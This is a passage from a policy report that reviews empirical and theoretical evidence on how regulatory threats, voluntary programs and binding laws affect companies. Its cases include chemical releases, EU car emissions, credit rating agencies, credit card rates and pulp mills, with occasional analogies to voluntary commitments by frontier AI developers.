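The trend may partly reflect a growing threat too. Total releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 40% in five years, and Maxwell and colleagues suggest that the inventory made campaigning easier because people could see who was polluting. But nobody collected the figures before 1987, so they can't show that the fall sped up. Pressure from investors may also have reduced releases. Maxwell and colleagues cite research showing that companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day the first figures came out, and that those with the largest losses later cut releases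 more than others in their industry.

The main weakness is the measure of threat. States with many conservationists may also have stricter inspectors or cleaner industries, and education and voting could affect pollution in ways unrelated to the threat of regulation. Montana was the only state where releases per dollar didn't fall. Maxwell and colleagues link this to its history of domination by a copper company, which may have made organizing harder, but one state is weak evidence.

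The law that created the Toxics Release Inventory may have strengthened the threat of further regulation. Congress required companies only to report their releases, but the reports gave campaigners the facts they needed to demand more.

### The 33/50 program

In February 1991 the EPA asked companies to cut releases of the same 17 chemicals from their 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Innes and Sam (2008) report in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* that the EPA eventually invited about 10,000 companies and 1,294 joined. A company that joined had to file a plan, but the EPA couldn't penalize it for missing the targets.

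Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 52% between 1990 and 1996, while releases of the other chemicals in the inventory fell by 25%. Companies that joined the program cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by 59%, compared with 43% for companies that didn't join. The program seems to have met its final goal a year early.

The choice of baseline made the goal easier to meet, because any cut between 1988 and 1991 counted towards it. According to the National Academies, government auditors found that participants had started cutting releases well before the program began. International rules were also phasing out two of the 17 chemicals for damaging the ozone layer, although these two made up less than 15% of releases in 1988.

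The harder problem is that companies already planning to cut pollution may have joined to get credit for it. Researchers have tried to correct for this in different ways and reached different answers.

*EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) found that joining the program led to a statistically significant fall in chemical companies' releases between 1991 and 1993. Innes and Sam put that fall at under 19%. They studied 319 manufacturers in many industries and estimated a much larger effect, with joining cutting releases by a total of more than 45% of what participants had emitted in 1990.

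Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, studied 2,034 factories whose parent companies had all joined the 33/50 program. Releases fell by 46% at the 126 factories that made their own commitment and by 43% at the 1,908 that didn't. After adjusting for other differences, Vidovic and Khanna found that a factory's own commitment had no significant effect. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, also used records of which factories took part, but found that participants cut releases significantly faster.

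| Study | Comparison | Effect of joining |
|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Damon | Chemical companies that joined or didn't | Under 19% |
| Innes and Sam | Manufacturers that joined or didn't | Over 45% |
| Vidovic and Khanna | Factories with and without their own commitment, all owned by companies that joined | None detected |
| Bi and Khanna | Factories that took part or didn't | Significantly faster cuts |

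The choice of comparison could explain much of the disagreement. If a company's promise led it to clean up all its factories, Vidovic and Khanna's method would miss the improvement because it appears in both groups. Innes and Sam's method can credit the program with cuts that would have happened anyway, if their statistical correction doesn't fully capture which companies were already going to improve. They found that 70% to 85% of the effect came in the program's first full year, which is fast for companies that were only starting to plan but would fit companies that signed up with cuts already under way. However, participants in their sample had made smaller percentage cuts before the program than other companies.

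Innes and Sam also found that a company that had recently faced enforcement action under the Clean Air Act was about 12 percentage points more likely to join. By 1995, participants faced a 44% lower chance of enforcement action and at least a quarter fewer inspections than if they hadn't joined, even though the EPA had said that joining wouldn't affect enforcement. Many companies may therefore have joined more to get relief from an existing law than to prevent a new one. The EPA may also have gotten the pollution cuts in exchange for leniency. Because Innes and Sam tracked only the 17 chemicals, their estimate leaves out any other pollution that the missing inspections would have prevented.

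They did find some evidence of forestalling. A 1% rise in Sierra Club membership in the states where a company operated was associated with about 0.3% lower releases. This result, based on data from individual companies, supports Maxwell and colleagues, though it passes only a lenient statistical test.

### Threats to companies that never signed

Comparing companies that joined a program with those that didn't measures the effect of the program but can miss the effect of the threat behind it. A new law on the 17 chemicals would have applied to every company that released them. If fear of such a law led all companies to cut releases by 30%, and joining made no further difference, the comparison would show an effect of zero.

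Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2007) avoid this mistake in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs* by measuring a voluntary program and the threat of regulation separately. They report that the EPA started its Strategic Goals Program for metal finishers, which coat and polish metal parts, while there was a credible threat of regulation. They found no robust evidence that joining the program reduced emissions, but a stronger threat was associated with larger cuts, both for companies that joined and for those that didn't. This is probably the most direct evidence in favor of threats, although it is a correlation, and factories facing the strongest threat may also have had the most room to improve.

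Most American voluntary programs are a poor test of threats because they begin after a threat has failed. Thomas Lyon gives an example in the magazine *Regulation* (2003). In early 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax, but it gave up by June after political resistance. It then created voluntary programs such as Climate Wise, which offered companies advice and publicity for saving energy. Lyon warns that an industry has more reason to fight a bill if it expects a friendly program to follow the bill's failure.

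Such programs have achieved little. Pizer, Morgenstern and Shih (2011) compared companies in Climate Wise with similar ones outside it, and estimated that joining cut spending on fuel and electricity by no more than 10%, and probably by less than 5%. Morgenstern and Pizer's *Reality Check* (2007) brought together evaluations of voluntary programs in the United States, Europe and Japan, and concluded that the programs produced real but limited gains and that governments seeking major changes shouldn't rely on them. But the programs' incentives varied widely, so their average effect doesn't show what a credible threat would have added.

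Without outside pressure, companies may not even make changes that save them money. Lyon recounts that the Natural Resources Defense Council helped Dow Chemical cut toxic emissions at a Michigan plant by 37%, which saved the company $5.6 million a year. The group then invited 65 other companies to try something similar, and none accepted.

### The chemical industry's own program

Responsible Care, a chemical industry program, began under a much stronger threat. After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, a survey found that Americans trusted chemical companies about as little as tobacco companies. The chemical industry's trade association feared new laws and required every member to follow the program's codes of practice on health, safety and the environment. Lyon reports that the association's president later called the program "the industry's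 franchise to operate".

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the Toxic Release Inventory to compare members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies, controlling for size and line of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox attribute this to the lack of penalties. A company could join and benefit from the program's reputation while doing very little, because the association didn't check its performance or expel members that fell short.

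Their study shares the weakness of the 33/50 comparisons. Bhopal threatened the whole industry, so non-members may have been cleaning up for the same reason as members, and the result doesn't show that the threat failed. It suggests that membership was a poor sign of which companies were responding to the threat. Some members may also have used the program to resist further demands. Maxwell and colleagues cite a report that Union Carbide pointed to Responsible Care when it refused to adopt stricter environmental practices.

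### Which factories kept their promises

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when companies that promise to police themselves go on to comply better with the law. Short and Toffel followed US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that made the promise did so under an EPA policy, which lets a company avoid much or all of the punitive part of a fine if it finds its own violations, reports them promptly and fixes them.

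The study distinguished two kinds of pressure that people often lump together. One is heavy surveillance, in which inspectors closely watch a facility and its competitors. The other is an explicit threat of sanctions, in which the agency warns a facility that it will act against it if it doesn't come forward.

Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments under heavy surveillance, but less likely to if they had made those commitments in response to an explicit threat. Facilities with a history of violations were also less likely to follow through.

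Short and Toffel's earlier article, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if the EPA had recently inspected them, taken action against them or singled them out for scrutiny. So an explicit threat may lead more companies to make promises but a smaller share to keep them. Suppose a threat persuades ten companies to make a promise and three keep it, while steady inspection persuades six and five keep it. Counting only promises would make the threat look more effective, even though fewer companies kept theirs.

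Short and Toffel think that explicit coercion weakens a company's own sense that it should obey the law, so managers who felt forced to make a commitment do only what it takes to end the pressure. Another explanation is that a threat draws in companies that never wanted to improve, while companies that volunteer without a threat already intended to improve. The study can't fully separate these explanations, because the EPA didn't choose at random which facilities to threaten or inspect. Either way, a promise made under an explicit threat is weaker evidence of future effort than a promise made without one.

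A pending bill can threaten companies, but it does not put them under surveillance. The Clean Air Act gave inspectors the right to enter these factories, so the pressure that made promises credible came from an enacted law. Supporters of binding rules can take this as evidence for statutory powers of inspection, but not as evidence that strict penalties alone would work. The threats that Short and Toffel studied also concerned violations of existing law, which may differ from the threat of a new law.

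Voluntary commitments in AI have mostly come with the less effective combination, a threat of regulation without inspection. When seven developers made their commitments at the White House in 2023, officials were openly planning regulation, but nobody had a legal right to inspect the companies' testing.

### European cars, from agreement to law

European carmakers first made a voluntary agreement under threat of regulation, then faced a binding law on the same emissions. In 1998 their trade association promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer by 2008. The Commission said it would propose a law if they fell short. Japanese and Korean carmakers made similar promises for 2009.

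The average new car in the European Union emitted about 186 grams in 1995, so reaching the target required a fall of about 3.5 grams a year. The industry began fairly well, largely because buyers were switching to diesel cars, which use less fuel, but progress then slowed. In February 2007 the Commission announced that it would legislate, and it published its proposal that December. The average in 2008 was still about 154 grams.

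The EU adopted the law in April 2009. It set a fleet average of 130 grams, phased in from 2012 to 2015, and gave each company its own target based on the weight of its cars. A company that missed its target by 10 grams would owe €710 for every car it sold, or €710 million on a million cars.

These are approximate averages from the European Environment Agency's monitoring data:

| Period | State of the rules | Grams per kilometer | Change per year |
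|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Voluntary agreement | 172 to 161 | −1.8 |
| 2006–2008 | Law announced and pending | 161 to 154 | −3.5 |
| 2008–2015 | Law adopted and phased in | 154 to 120 | −4.9 |
| 2015–2019 | Law fully in force | 120 to 122 | +0.5 |

This evidence gives some support to both sides of the dispute. The pace of progress roughly doubled once the threat became a specific bill, before the law required anything. Progress was faster still after the law passed, and carmakers got below 130 grams two years early. Average emissions then rose slightly until 2020, when a stricter limit of 95 grams began to apply and they fell by about 14 grams in a single year.

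Other causes complicate the comparison. Oil prices reached a record in July 2008, which made fuel-efficient cars more attractive. France began taxing new cars according to their emissions in January 2008, and several governments paid people to scrap old cars in 2009, which boosted sales of small ones. After 2015, buyers turned away from diesel following the Volkswagen scandal and bought more SUVs. There is no similar market without the law to compare against, so it is hard to tell how much of the change these causes explain.

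The official figures also came from laboratory tests, and carmakers learned to get lower emissions in the laboratory than on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared test results with drivers' own fuel records in its *From Laboratory to Road* series. Actual emissions were about 9% above the official figure for cars sold in 2001 and about 40% above for those sold in 2015. On these numbers, actual emissions fell from about 185 grams to 168, a third of the official improvement. Much of the gap opened after the law passed, so the table overstates how much more companies did under the law than under the threat.

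The agreement also suffered from free-riding. Its target applied to the whole industry, and the association had no way to make any one company do its share. By 2008 Fiat and Peugeot-Citroën, which sold many small cars, had roughly reached 140 grams, while Daimler was still far above it. The law's individual targets and fines made each company responsible for its own average.

### Size, duration and the companies that respond

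Threats seem to reduce pollution, but most of the measured effects are modest. Innes and Sam's estimate of 45% is the exception, and it measures the effect of joining a program that brought relief from inspections. In the car industry, a specific bill with a date did more than years of general warnings. This fits the bargaining theory, in which companies do more as a law becomes more likely, though fuel prices in 2008 could explain part of the acceleration.

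There is less evidence on how long the effects last. Participants in the 33/50 program made most of their extra cuts in the first year and mostly kept them through 1995. The European law didn't bring steady improvement either. Carmakers improved as a deadline approached and stopped when the next one was years away.

The companies that sign up are often large and already under scrutiny. In Innes and Sam's sample, participants had nearly seven times as many employees on average as other companies and were more than four times as likely to have faced recent enforcement action. Frontier AI developers are similarly visible, so they will probably keep signing agreements. Short and Toffel's results give more reason to doubt that companies with poor records will keep the agreements they sign, and those are the companies that advocates of binding rules worry about most.

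Some companies respond because they expect to profit from a stricter rule. In 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop making CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, by 1999. An international treaty at the time only required production to halve by that date. DuPont was the largest producer, but it was also ahead of its rivals in developing substitutes. In 1990, governments changed the treaty to require a complete phase-out. Lyon thinks DuPont's promise helped persuade them by showing that the change was affordable.

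## Before and after enactment: evidence from finance

The European carmakers were unusual in facing first a threat and then a law on the same emissions. Finance offers more such cases, and researchers have closely studied one of them, the credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, controlled 97% of the regulated US market through 2013 (deHaan, 2016, *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*), so the industry is about as concentrated as frontier AI. The agencies faced possible regulation from 2002 and a strict new law from 2010.

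Credit rating agencies grade bonds from AAA down to D, for default. Bonds rated BBB− or higher are investment grade, and the rest are speculative, or junk. The company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating, which tempts the agency to be generous.

### Credit ratings after Enron

Enron and WorldCom collapsed in the early 2000s, and critics said credit rating agencies had been slow to spot trouble at both companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to investigate the agencies' role. Congress didn't pass a law on how the SEC should oversee them until September 2006, so the agencies faced the threat of regulation for about four years before it was enacted.

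Cheng and Neamtiu (2009), in *An empirical analysis of changes in credit rating properties*, found that ratings became more timely, more accurate and less volatile during those years. They conclude that the rating agencies hadn't been using the best methods or making their best effort, and did better once possible regulation or damage to their reputations threatened their market power.

A stronger economy might also make ratings look better, so it helps to compare the big agencies, which charge issuers, with agencies that sell their ratings to investors. The investor-paid agencies used to change their ratings first. Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis (2013), in *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness...*, found that this lead weakened after the US reforms of 2002 to 2006. The big agencies had apparently begun to catch up, which a stronger economy alone wouldn't explain.

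They had also become stricter. Alp (2013), in *Structural Shifts in Credit Rating Standards*, estimates that ratings dropped by 1.5 notches after 2002 because standards tightened. (A notch is one step on the scale, such as from BBB to BBB−.)

### Credit ratings after Dodd-Frank

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 made it easier to sue a rating agency. Investors previously had to prove that the agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. Under the Act, they had to prove only that it knowingly or recklessly failed to conduct a reasonable investigation of the bond. The Act also let the SEC suspend an agency's registration for a whole class of securities if its ratings were inaccurate.

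Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, found no improvement in corporate bond ratings. They studied 26,625 rating announcements from January 2006 to May 2012, excluding financial companies. They counted a false warning whenever an agency gave a junk rating to a bond that didn't default within a year. They also measured how far prices fell after a downgrade, since investors should react less to a less informative downgrade.

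| Average | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| False warnings, as a share of ratings | 44.8% | 39.2% |
| Fall in bond price after a downgrade | 1.02% | 0.65% |
| Fall in share price after a downgrade | 2.46% | 1.25% |

The share of false warnings fell because companies' finances recovered after the financial crisis, but Dimitrov and colleagues calculate that it should have fallen much further. After adjusting for the recovery, they find that the odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high under the law, which implies that the share would have dropped to about a quarter without it.

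The effect was strongest in industries where Fitch had few customers. Moody's and S&P earn more there, so they have more to lose from a damaged reputation. The odds of a false warning rose about eightfold in those industries and by only a third elsewhere.

Dimitrov and colleagues also tested whether the agencies had reacted to the bill before it passed. They moved the start of the post-law period back a year to July 2009, when the first version of the bill appeared, and the extra strictness in industries with little competition from Fitch fell by more than half. The agencies seem to have reacted mainly to the law itself, although the first version of the bill contained little about them.

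### Penalties for being wrong in one direction

Dimitrov and colleagues attribute the agencies' worse performance under the law to the kind of penalty that Congress chose, so the agencies' record may not show that threats work better than laws. Investors sue when a highly rated bond defaults but not when a junk bond pays its debts, which gives agencies a reason to rate bonds too low.

Suppose that giving a bond a junk rating costs an agency $1 million in lost business, and that lawsuits cost it $20 million if a bond it rated investment grade defaults. The agency will rate any bond with less than a 5% chance of default investment grade. If the law raises the cost of lawsuits to $50 million, the cutoff drops to 2%. Bonds with a risk between 2% and 5% are now rated junk, though the agency has learned nothing new about them. Because a junk rating now covers a wider range of companies, investors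 learn less from it.

Liability can also make an agency investigate more carefully before it gives a high rating. Congress evidently hoped for this when it made liability depend on the quality of the investigation. But investors still sue only after a default, so an agency can protect itself more easily by lowering its ratings.

A regulated company can also refuse to take part. Another provision made rating agencies liable as experts for ratings that appeared in the registration documents for new securities. The agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings, and the market for asset-backed securities froze. The SEC then suspended the provision for those securities because the penalty, like the threat to close the car industry in 1975, was too disruptive to use.

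### Whether ratings got worse at all

A correct rating can still count as a false warning. If an agency correctly gives junk ratings to 100 bonds that each have a 3% chance of defaulting within a year, about 97 will count as false warnings. The measure therefore mostly reflects how strict the agencies are, and they had also become stricter under the threat of regulation. When Dimitrov and colleagues ran the same test around the 2001 recession, they found lower ratings and more false warnings afterwards, roughly when Cheng and Neamtiu found that accuracy was improving. But price reactions to downgrades didn't weaken that time.

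Congress was more worried about missed defaults, in which a highly rated bond fails. Dimitrov and colleagues' sample contains no default within a year of an investment-grade rating, so it couldn't show any reduction in missed defaults. deHaan used data that began earlier, comparing ratings from 2004 to mid-2007 with ratings during the crisis and up to 2013. Of the bonds that defaulted before the crisis, 27% had been investment grade a year earlier, compared with none of those that defaulted during or after it.

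Ratings also ranked bonds by risk more accurately after the crisis, and large downgrades became rarer. Most of deHaan's tests showed no change or an improvement, even when the later period began with the signing of Dodd-Frank. This evidence suggests that the agencies behaved much the same under the law as under the threat of it, becoming stricter without becoming less accurate.

The weaker price reactions then need another explanation. deHaan suggests that investors stopped trusting the agencies after their failures in the crisis. Lenders relied less on ratings when setting loan terms, then began to use them again a few years later. They lost less confidence in Fitch, which had played a smaller part in those failures.

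Dodd-Frank may also have deprived rating agencies of some information when it ended an exemption that had let companies share nonpublic information with them. *Are Bond Ratings Informative?* found that share prices stopped responding significantly to rating changes after the exemption ended, although bond prices still did. The agencies argued that the change was unlikely to have much effect, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating Issuance* (2017). If the agencies did lose information, this provision, which was unrelated to penalties, made downgrades less useful.

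The crisis makes it hard to credit Dodd-Frank with the improvement either. In July 2008, before adopting its new rules, the SEC praised the rating agencies for already fixing weaknesses it had found. Dodd-Frank left many details to the SEC, which still hadn't settled its rules on the agencies' internal controls in April 2014, so after enactment the agencies faced both a new liability law and a long list of pending rules. No law set a minimum level of accuracy for ratings, as laws do for bank capital, so there was no fixed standard to which the agencies could reduce their efforts.

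### The mortgage ratings

While corporate ratings were improving under the threat, the same agencies were giving top grades to securities built from home loans, which earned them record revenues in the mid-2000s. Many of these securities were collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which bundle other debts and divide the income among investors. Mass downgrades began in July 2007. Within two years the agencies had downgraded 90% of the CDOs they had rated AAA between 2005 and 2007, and 80% had become junk. Historically, far fewer than 1% of AAA ratings had fallen that far.

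The threat had followed the failures of two ordinary corporations, and the improvement came in corporate ratings. deHaan points out that separate departments rated corporations and mortgage securities. The agencies had rated corporations for a century, and outsiders could check their work against company accounts and analysts' reports, but they had rated mortgage securities for about ten years, often with little public information about the underlying loans. A company under threat has most reason to fix what its critics are watching, which tends to be whatever failed most recently.

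The earlier 2006 Act might not have helped. It tried to improve ratings partly by increasing competition, but research cited by Dimitrov and colleagues found that Moody's and S&P gave lower-quality ratings where Fitch competed with them more. The later evidence does not show whether Dodd-Frank fixed the original problem, because deHaan studied only corporate bonds, as did Dimitrov and colleagues.

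### Credit card rates under a threatened cap

The US credit card industry faced a much shorter and sharper threat. On 11 November 1991, President George H. W. Bush said at a state dinner that he wanted credit card rates to fall. The Senate voted 74 to 19 for a 14% cap on the next business day. The largest card issuers were charging 19.8%, almost the same as in 1982. Within about a week the House looked unlikely to agree. But members of Congress proposed taking up the cap again in 12 or 18 months, and the threat didn't fade until the following April.

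Stango (2003), in *Strategic Responses to Regulatory Threat in the Credit Card Market*, examined how credit card interest rates changed afterward. The average rate fell by more than half a percentage point within a year and by well over two percentage points within three years. In data on nearly 200 issuers, the 20 largest, which politicians had singled out, appear to have cut their rates by about one percentage point more than the others around 1992.

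Most of the fall came after the threat had passed. Stango accepts that much of it probably had other causes, such as competition from AT&T and other new entrants. Share prices are a cleaner test because they react within days. Shares in the big issuers fell by over 10% in the ten days after the president's remark, compared with nearly 4% for the whole market. When one of these issuers announced a rate cut during the threat, its shares rose by more than 10% on average, and its rivals' shares rose by 4% to 6%. Cuts at other times had no significant effect on either.

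Rivals' shares rose when one issuer cut its prices, evidently because investors thought the cut made a cap less likely for everyone. The rise is also a measure of what rivals gained by free-riding on another issuer's cut, but its size is uncertain because only three announcements during the threat were usable.

Congress eventually regulated credit cards through the CARD Act of 2009, which limited several fees. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2014) studied the Act's effect using data on more than 150 million accounts. The limits cut the yearly cost of borrowing by 1.7% of the average balance, and by more than 5.5% for customers with the lowest credit scores. Issuers don't appear to have made up the lost revenue elsewhere.

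The two episodes are 18 years apart and concern different charges, so the figures don't show that laws work better than threats. The difference in charges is still informative, because the threat lowered the interest rate, which politicians were quoting, while the law reduced fees that many customers barely noticed. Stango cites similar results from other industries. During the 1979 oil crisis, large American oil companies held prices down more than others, particularly on the type of oil that consumers were more aware of. Drug companies with long-lasting patents, which had the most to lose from price controls, restrained their prices more during the health care debate of the early 1990s.

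### Disclosing just enough

Companies can also respond to a threat by disclosing more. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) models two companies that compete for investors' money while a regulator considers forcing them to disclose more. For example, if full disclosure were worth $100 million to investors and a disclosure law cost $30 million to run, the law would no longer be worth passing once the companies volunteered information worth $70 million. In the model, companies with risky projects disclose that much and no more. The more expensive a law would be to run, the less they have to disclose to prevent it.

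Investors don't always lose from this. When the projects are fairly safe, both investors and managers may prefer voluntary disclosure to a law. In many cases, though, the companies can avert the law only if one discloses more than the other, and each would rather its rival did so.

The real cases that Suijs and Wielhouwer describe had different outcomes. In the early 1990s, companies disclosed more about their environmental liabilities when the SEC threatened to act, but still not enough, and more regulation followed in 1996. In 2007, Harvey Pitt, a former head of the SEC, publicly warned hedge funds that if they didn't regulate themselves, the government would. Both the United States and the European Union later regulated them. Companies' reports on social responsibility, by contrast, remained mostly voluntary.

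### Proposed rules across the economy

In *Follow the Pipeline*, Chang, Kalmenovitz and Lopez-Lira (2024) measured responses to pending rules on a much larger scale. They tracked nearly 43,000 rules that US federal agencies had proposed or planned since 1995. Proposals were pending for an average of 29 months, and about two-thirds became final rules. To estimate which proposals mattered to which companies, the researchers compared the proposals' topics with what executives discussed on calls with investors between 2008 and 2021.

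When more of the pending rules concerned a company, its costs rose and its profits fell before any of those rules took effect. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to pending rules raised production costs by 0.31% and overheads by 0.10% of the company's assets. A comparable increase in rules already in force had an effect only 20–30% larger.

Almost all of the response came from proposals that were likely to become final. Those with a below-average chance had little or no effect. This supports the bargaining model, in which a company does little about a law that probably won't pass.

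Companies also cut their capital investment, especially when an agency proposed something unlike its usual rules. These results suggest that many companies would wait for the final text, which could take more than two years to arrive. They also weaken the argument that uncertainty leads companies to overshoot.

Large companies reacted less than small ones, and for the largest fifth the effect on production costs was indistinguishable from zero. Frontier developers or their owners are mostly very large, so they may react less too, though a bill written for a handful of companies is harder to ignore than a rule for a whole industry. It is also unclear what the extra money bought, because company accounts can count both a lawyer who reads draft rules and an engineer who tests for hazards as overhead. Companies in trouble might also talk more about regulation while their costs rise for other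 reasons, and Chang and colleagues can only partly adjust for that.

### What officials can observe

The threat of regulation encourages companies to show restraint only if officials can see that restraint. A credit card issuer's interest rate is public as soon as it changes. The quality of a credit rating becomes clear only when bonds default, which can take years, so rating agencies sold many bad mortgage ratings before anyone could prove they were bad. The risk that an AI model will cause a catastrophe may never become visible unless the catastrophe happens. Threats should therefore influence prices most, ratings less and catastrophic risk least.

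Extra caution also has a different value in AI than in credit ratings. A needless junk rating makes it harder for a sound company to borrow. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk and Corporate Finance* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less after Dodd-Frank than similar companies without ratings. Delaying a safe AI model also has drawbacks, but many safety advocates would accept them to avoid releasing a dangerous one. By their standards, a law could succeed by making developers more cautious, even if it didn't make them better at judging risk.

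The same caution would be less useful in safety reports. Developers and auditors who are penalized only for missing a danger have good reason to attach warnings to every model, and officials might then ignore the warnings that matter. Checking a random sample of safety tests, whether or not anything went wrong, would give companies a more direct reason to test carefully.

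## Does a legal minimum become a maximum?

Water pollution permits, bank capital rules and car emission limits set numerical thresholds, unlike the rules for credit ratings, so researchers can measure how far companies stay from those thresholds.

A minimum could turn into a ceiling in four ways:

- The law stops governments from requiring more, or even companies from doing more.
- Compliance protects a company from lawsuits, so extra effort brings no extra legal protection.
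- Managers treat the requirement as their target and stop when they reach it.
- A company that did more in the hope of forestalling the law loses that reason once the law passes.

### Laws that rule out more

When federal law displaces stricter state rules, companies usually remain free to exceed the federal requirements, as AI developers would under the federal proposals to displace state AI laws. But officials occasionally stop a company from doing more. In 2004 Creekstone Farms, a Kansas meatpacker, wanted to test all its cattle for mad cow disease so that it could sell beef to Japan again. The US Department of Agriculture, which tested only about 1% of slaughtered cattle, refused. Larger meatpackers had opposed the plan because customers might then have expected them to test all their cattle too. A federal appeals court sided with the department in 2008.

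Protection from lawsuits is more common. US courts normally treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence that a company was careful, but a jury can still decide that it should have done more. Alexis Geier, who was injured in a 1987 Honda without an airbag, argued that Honda should have installed one. Federal rules had let carmakers choose between airbags and other automatic restraints, and in 2000 the Supreme Court rejected her suit by five votes to four because it conflicted with that choice. The car safety statute says that compliance doesn't exempt a company from liability, so a clause like this may not be enough to preserve lawsuits.

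### When a company no longer needs to impress officials

A company that works harder on safety to weaken support for a law, as Malhotra describes, might cut back once the law passes anyway. Economists' signalling models, in which a company does something costly to reveal a fact that officials can't observe, give a less obvious reason why it might cut back.

Suppose officials plan to apply a new law leniently to companies that would find it expensive, but can't tell which ones those are. These are the yearly costs for two companies:

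| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict treatment | $50 million | $20 million |
| Lenient treatment | $15 million | $6 million |
| Value of leniency | $35 million | $14 million |

A voluntary safety program costs either company $20 million. Only A gains enough from leniency to run one, so officials who see the program can infer that A's costs are high. Once the law is in force, A no longer needs to show that its costs are high, so the company that had looked responsible cuts its spending to $15 million. Total spending still rises from $20 million to $35 million, because the law requires B to spend $20 million.

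Companies with other motives behave differently. In Maxwell's *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, a company with low costs may hold back before the law passes, because doing a lot would make it a target for strict enforcement. In Denicolò's *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (2008), by contrast, companies with an advantage in cleaner technology exceed the rules to show officials that compliance is cheap and to bring on tougher regulation. Such a company, as DuPont may have been with CFCs, has no reason to slow down when it gets the law it wanted.

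Early effort can also lower the minimum itself. In *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming*, Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell find that officials set a weaker standard when a leading company commits to a level of quality first.

There is little direct evidence that companies relax in this way after a law passes. Credit rating agencies stayed strict after Dodd-Frank, and European carmakers' official emissions fell faster under the emissions law than while it was pending. But that law required more than the carmakers had achieved voluntarily, so they had no room to relax. A law that requires less than the best companies already do would be a better test.

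### Why leaders might improve too

A higher minimum can also lead companies that already exceed it to improve. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) models companies that choose the quality of their products and then compete on price. Price competition is fiercer when products are similar, so each company wants its product to be different. When a minimum forces the lower-quality company to improve, the higher-quality one improves too so that their products stay different.

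Under the formulas in *Regulatory Standards Can Lead to Predation* (Lutz, 2005), if two companies are equally efficient and there is no regulation, the leader chooses a quality of 127 and the laggard 24, on an arbitrary scale. With a minimum of 40, the leader chooses 130. Its profit falls by more than a fifth, so it may well oppose the law even though its product improves. If the minimum is above about 48, the laggard can't make a profit and leaves the market. The leader then has no rival to stay ahead of and chooses 125, slightly less than it did before the law.

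The result depends on how companies compete. *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Napel and Oldehaver, 2009) assumes that companies choose how much to produce and let the market set prices. The leader still raises its quality, but by at most about 5.5% of the increase in the minimum. In *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards* (Garella, 2003), customers also care about brand or design, and the leader lowers its quality.

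| Companies compete on | Laggard's quality | Leader's quality |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and price | 24 → 40 | 127 → 130 |
| Quality and amount produced | 45 → 60 | 126 → 127 |
| Quality, price and brand | 156 → 250 | 356 → 344 |

Each row has its own scale. In the bottom row, brand loyalty already softens price competition, so the leader has less need to keep its quality far above the laggard's. When the laggard improves, it takes some of the leader's customers. With fewer sales to recoup its spending on quality, the leader spends less. *Environmental quality in a differentiated duopoly facing a minimum quality standard* (Farzin and Akao, 2013) also finds that when companies compete on quality alone, the leader lowers its quality but still exceeds the minimum.

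Even a minimum that every company already meets can affect quality if buyers can't judge it for themselves. In one of Garella's examples, such a standard assures buyers that an unknown newcomer isn't terrible. This reduces the established company's advantage, so that company lowers its quality. But if buyers are equally unsure about two similar companies, both may raise their quality.

Frontier AI is probably closer to the bottom row than the top one, since customers choose models for their abilities, their style and the software they work with. These economic models all assume that customers pay for quality. A bank might pay more for an AI model that doesn't leak its data, but it has much less reason to pay for a lower chance of a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. Competition for customers is therefore only a weak reason to expect a legal minimum to raise safety standards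 at the most careful developers.

### Pulp mills that stay well below their limits

Pulp mills, which turn wood into the raw material for paper, have permits that limit what they discharge into rivers and the sea. Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2003), in *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, studied 14 of these mills in Australia, New Zealand, British Columbia, Georgia and Washington State. They could compare discharges with permits for nine North American mills, which released on average 38% of the organic pollution and 36% of the suspended solids their permits allowed. The mill closest to its limit for organic pollution released 85% of the amount allowed.

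Part of the gap is a margin of safety. Equipment breaks down and discharges vary, so mills build treatment systems that can handle more than they normally need to. Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002), in *Social License and Environment Protection*, compare this to driving 5 miles an hour below the limit on a well-policed highway.

Local pressure also pushed mills beyond their permits. One manager told the researchers, "We have to continuously convince the public we have a right to exist." One mill spent $13 million on odor control that no law required, and complaints fell from more than 300 a year to about 50. Two mills in Washington faced the same laws and agencies but different communities. One stood in view of downtown offices in a city with active environmental groups, while the other was the main employer in a small town. The city mill released about a quarter as much organic pollution,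 even after adjusting for the other mill's older process.

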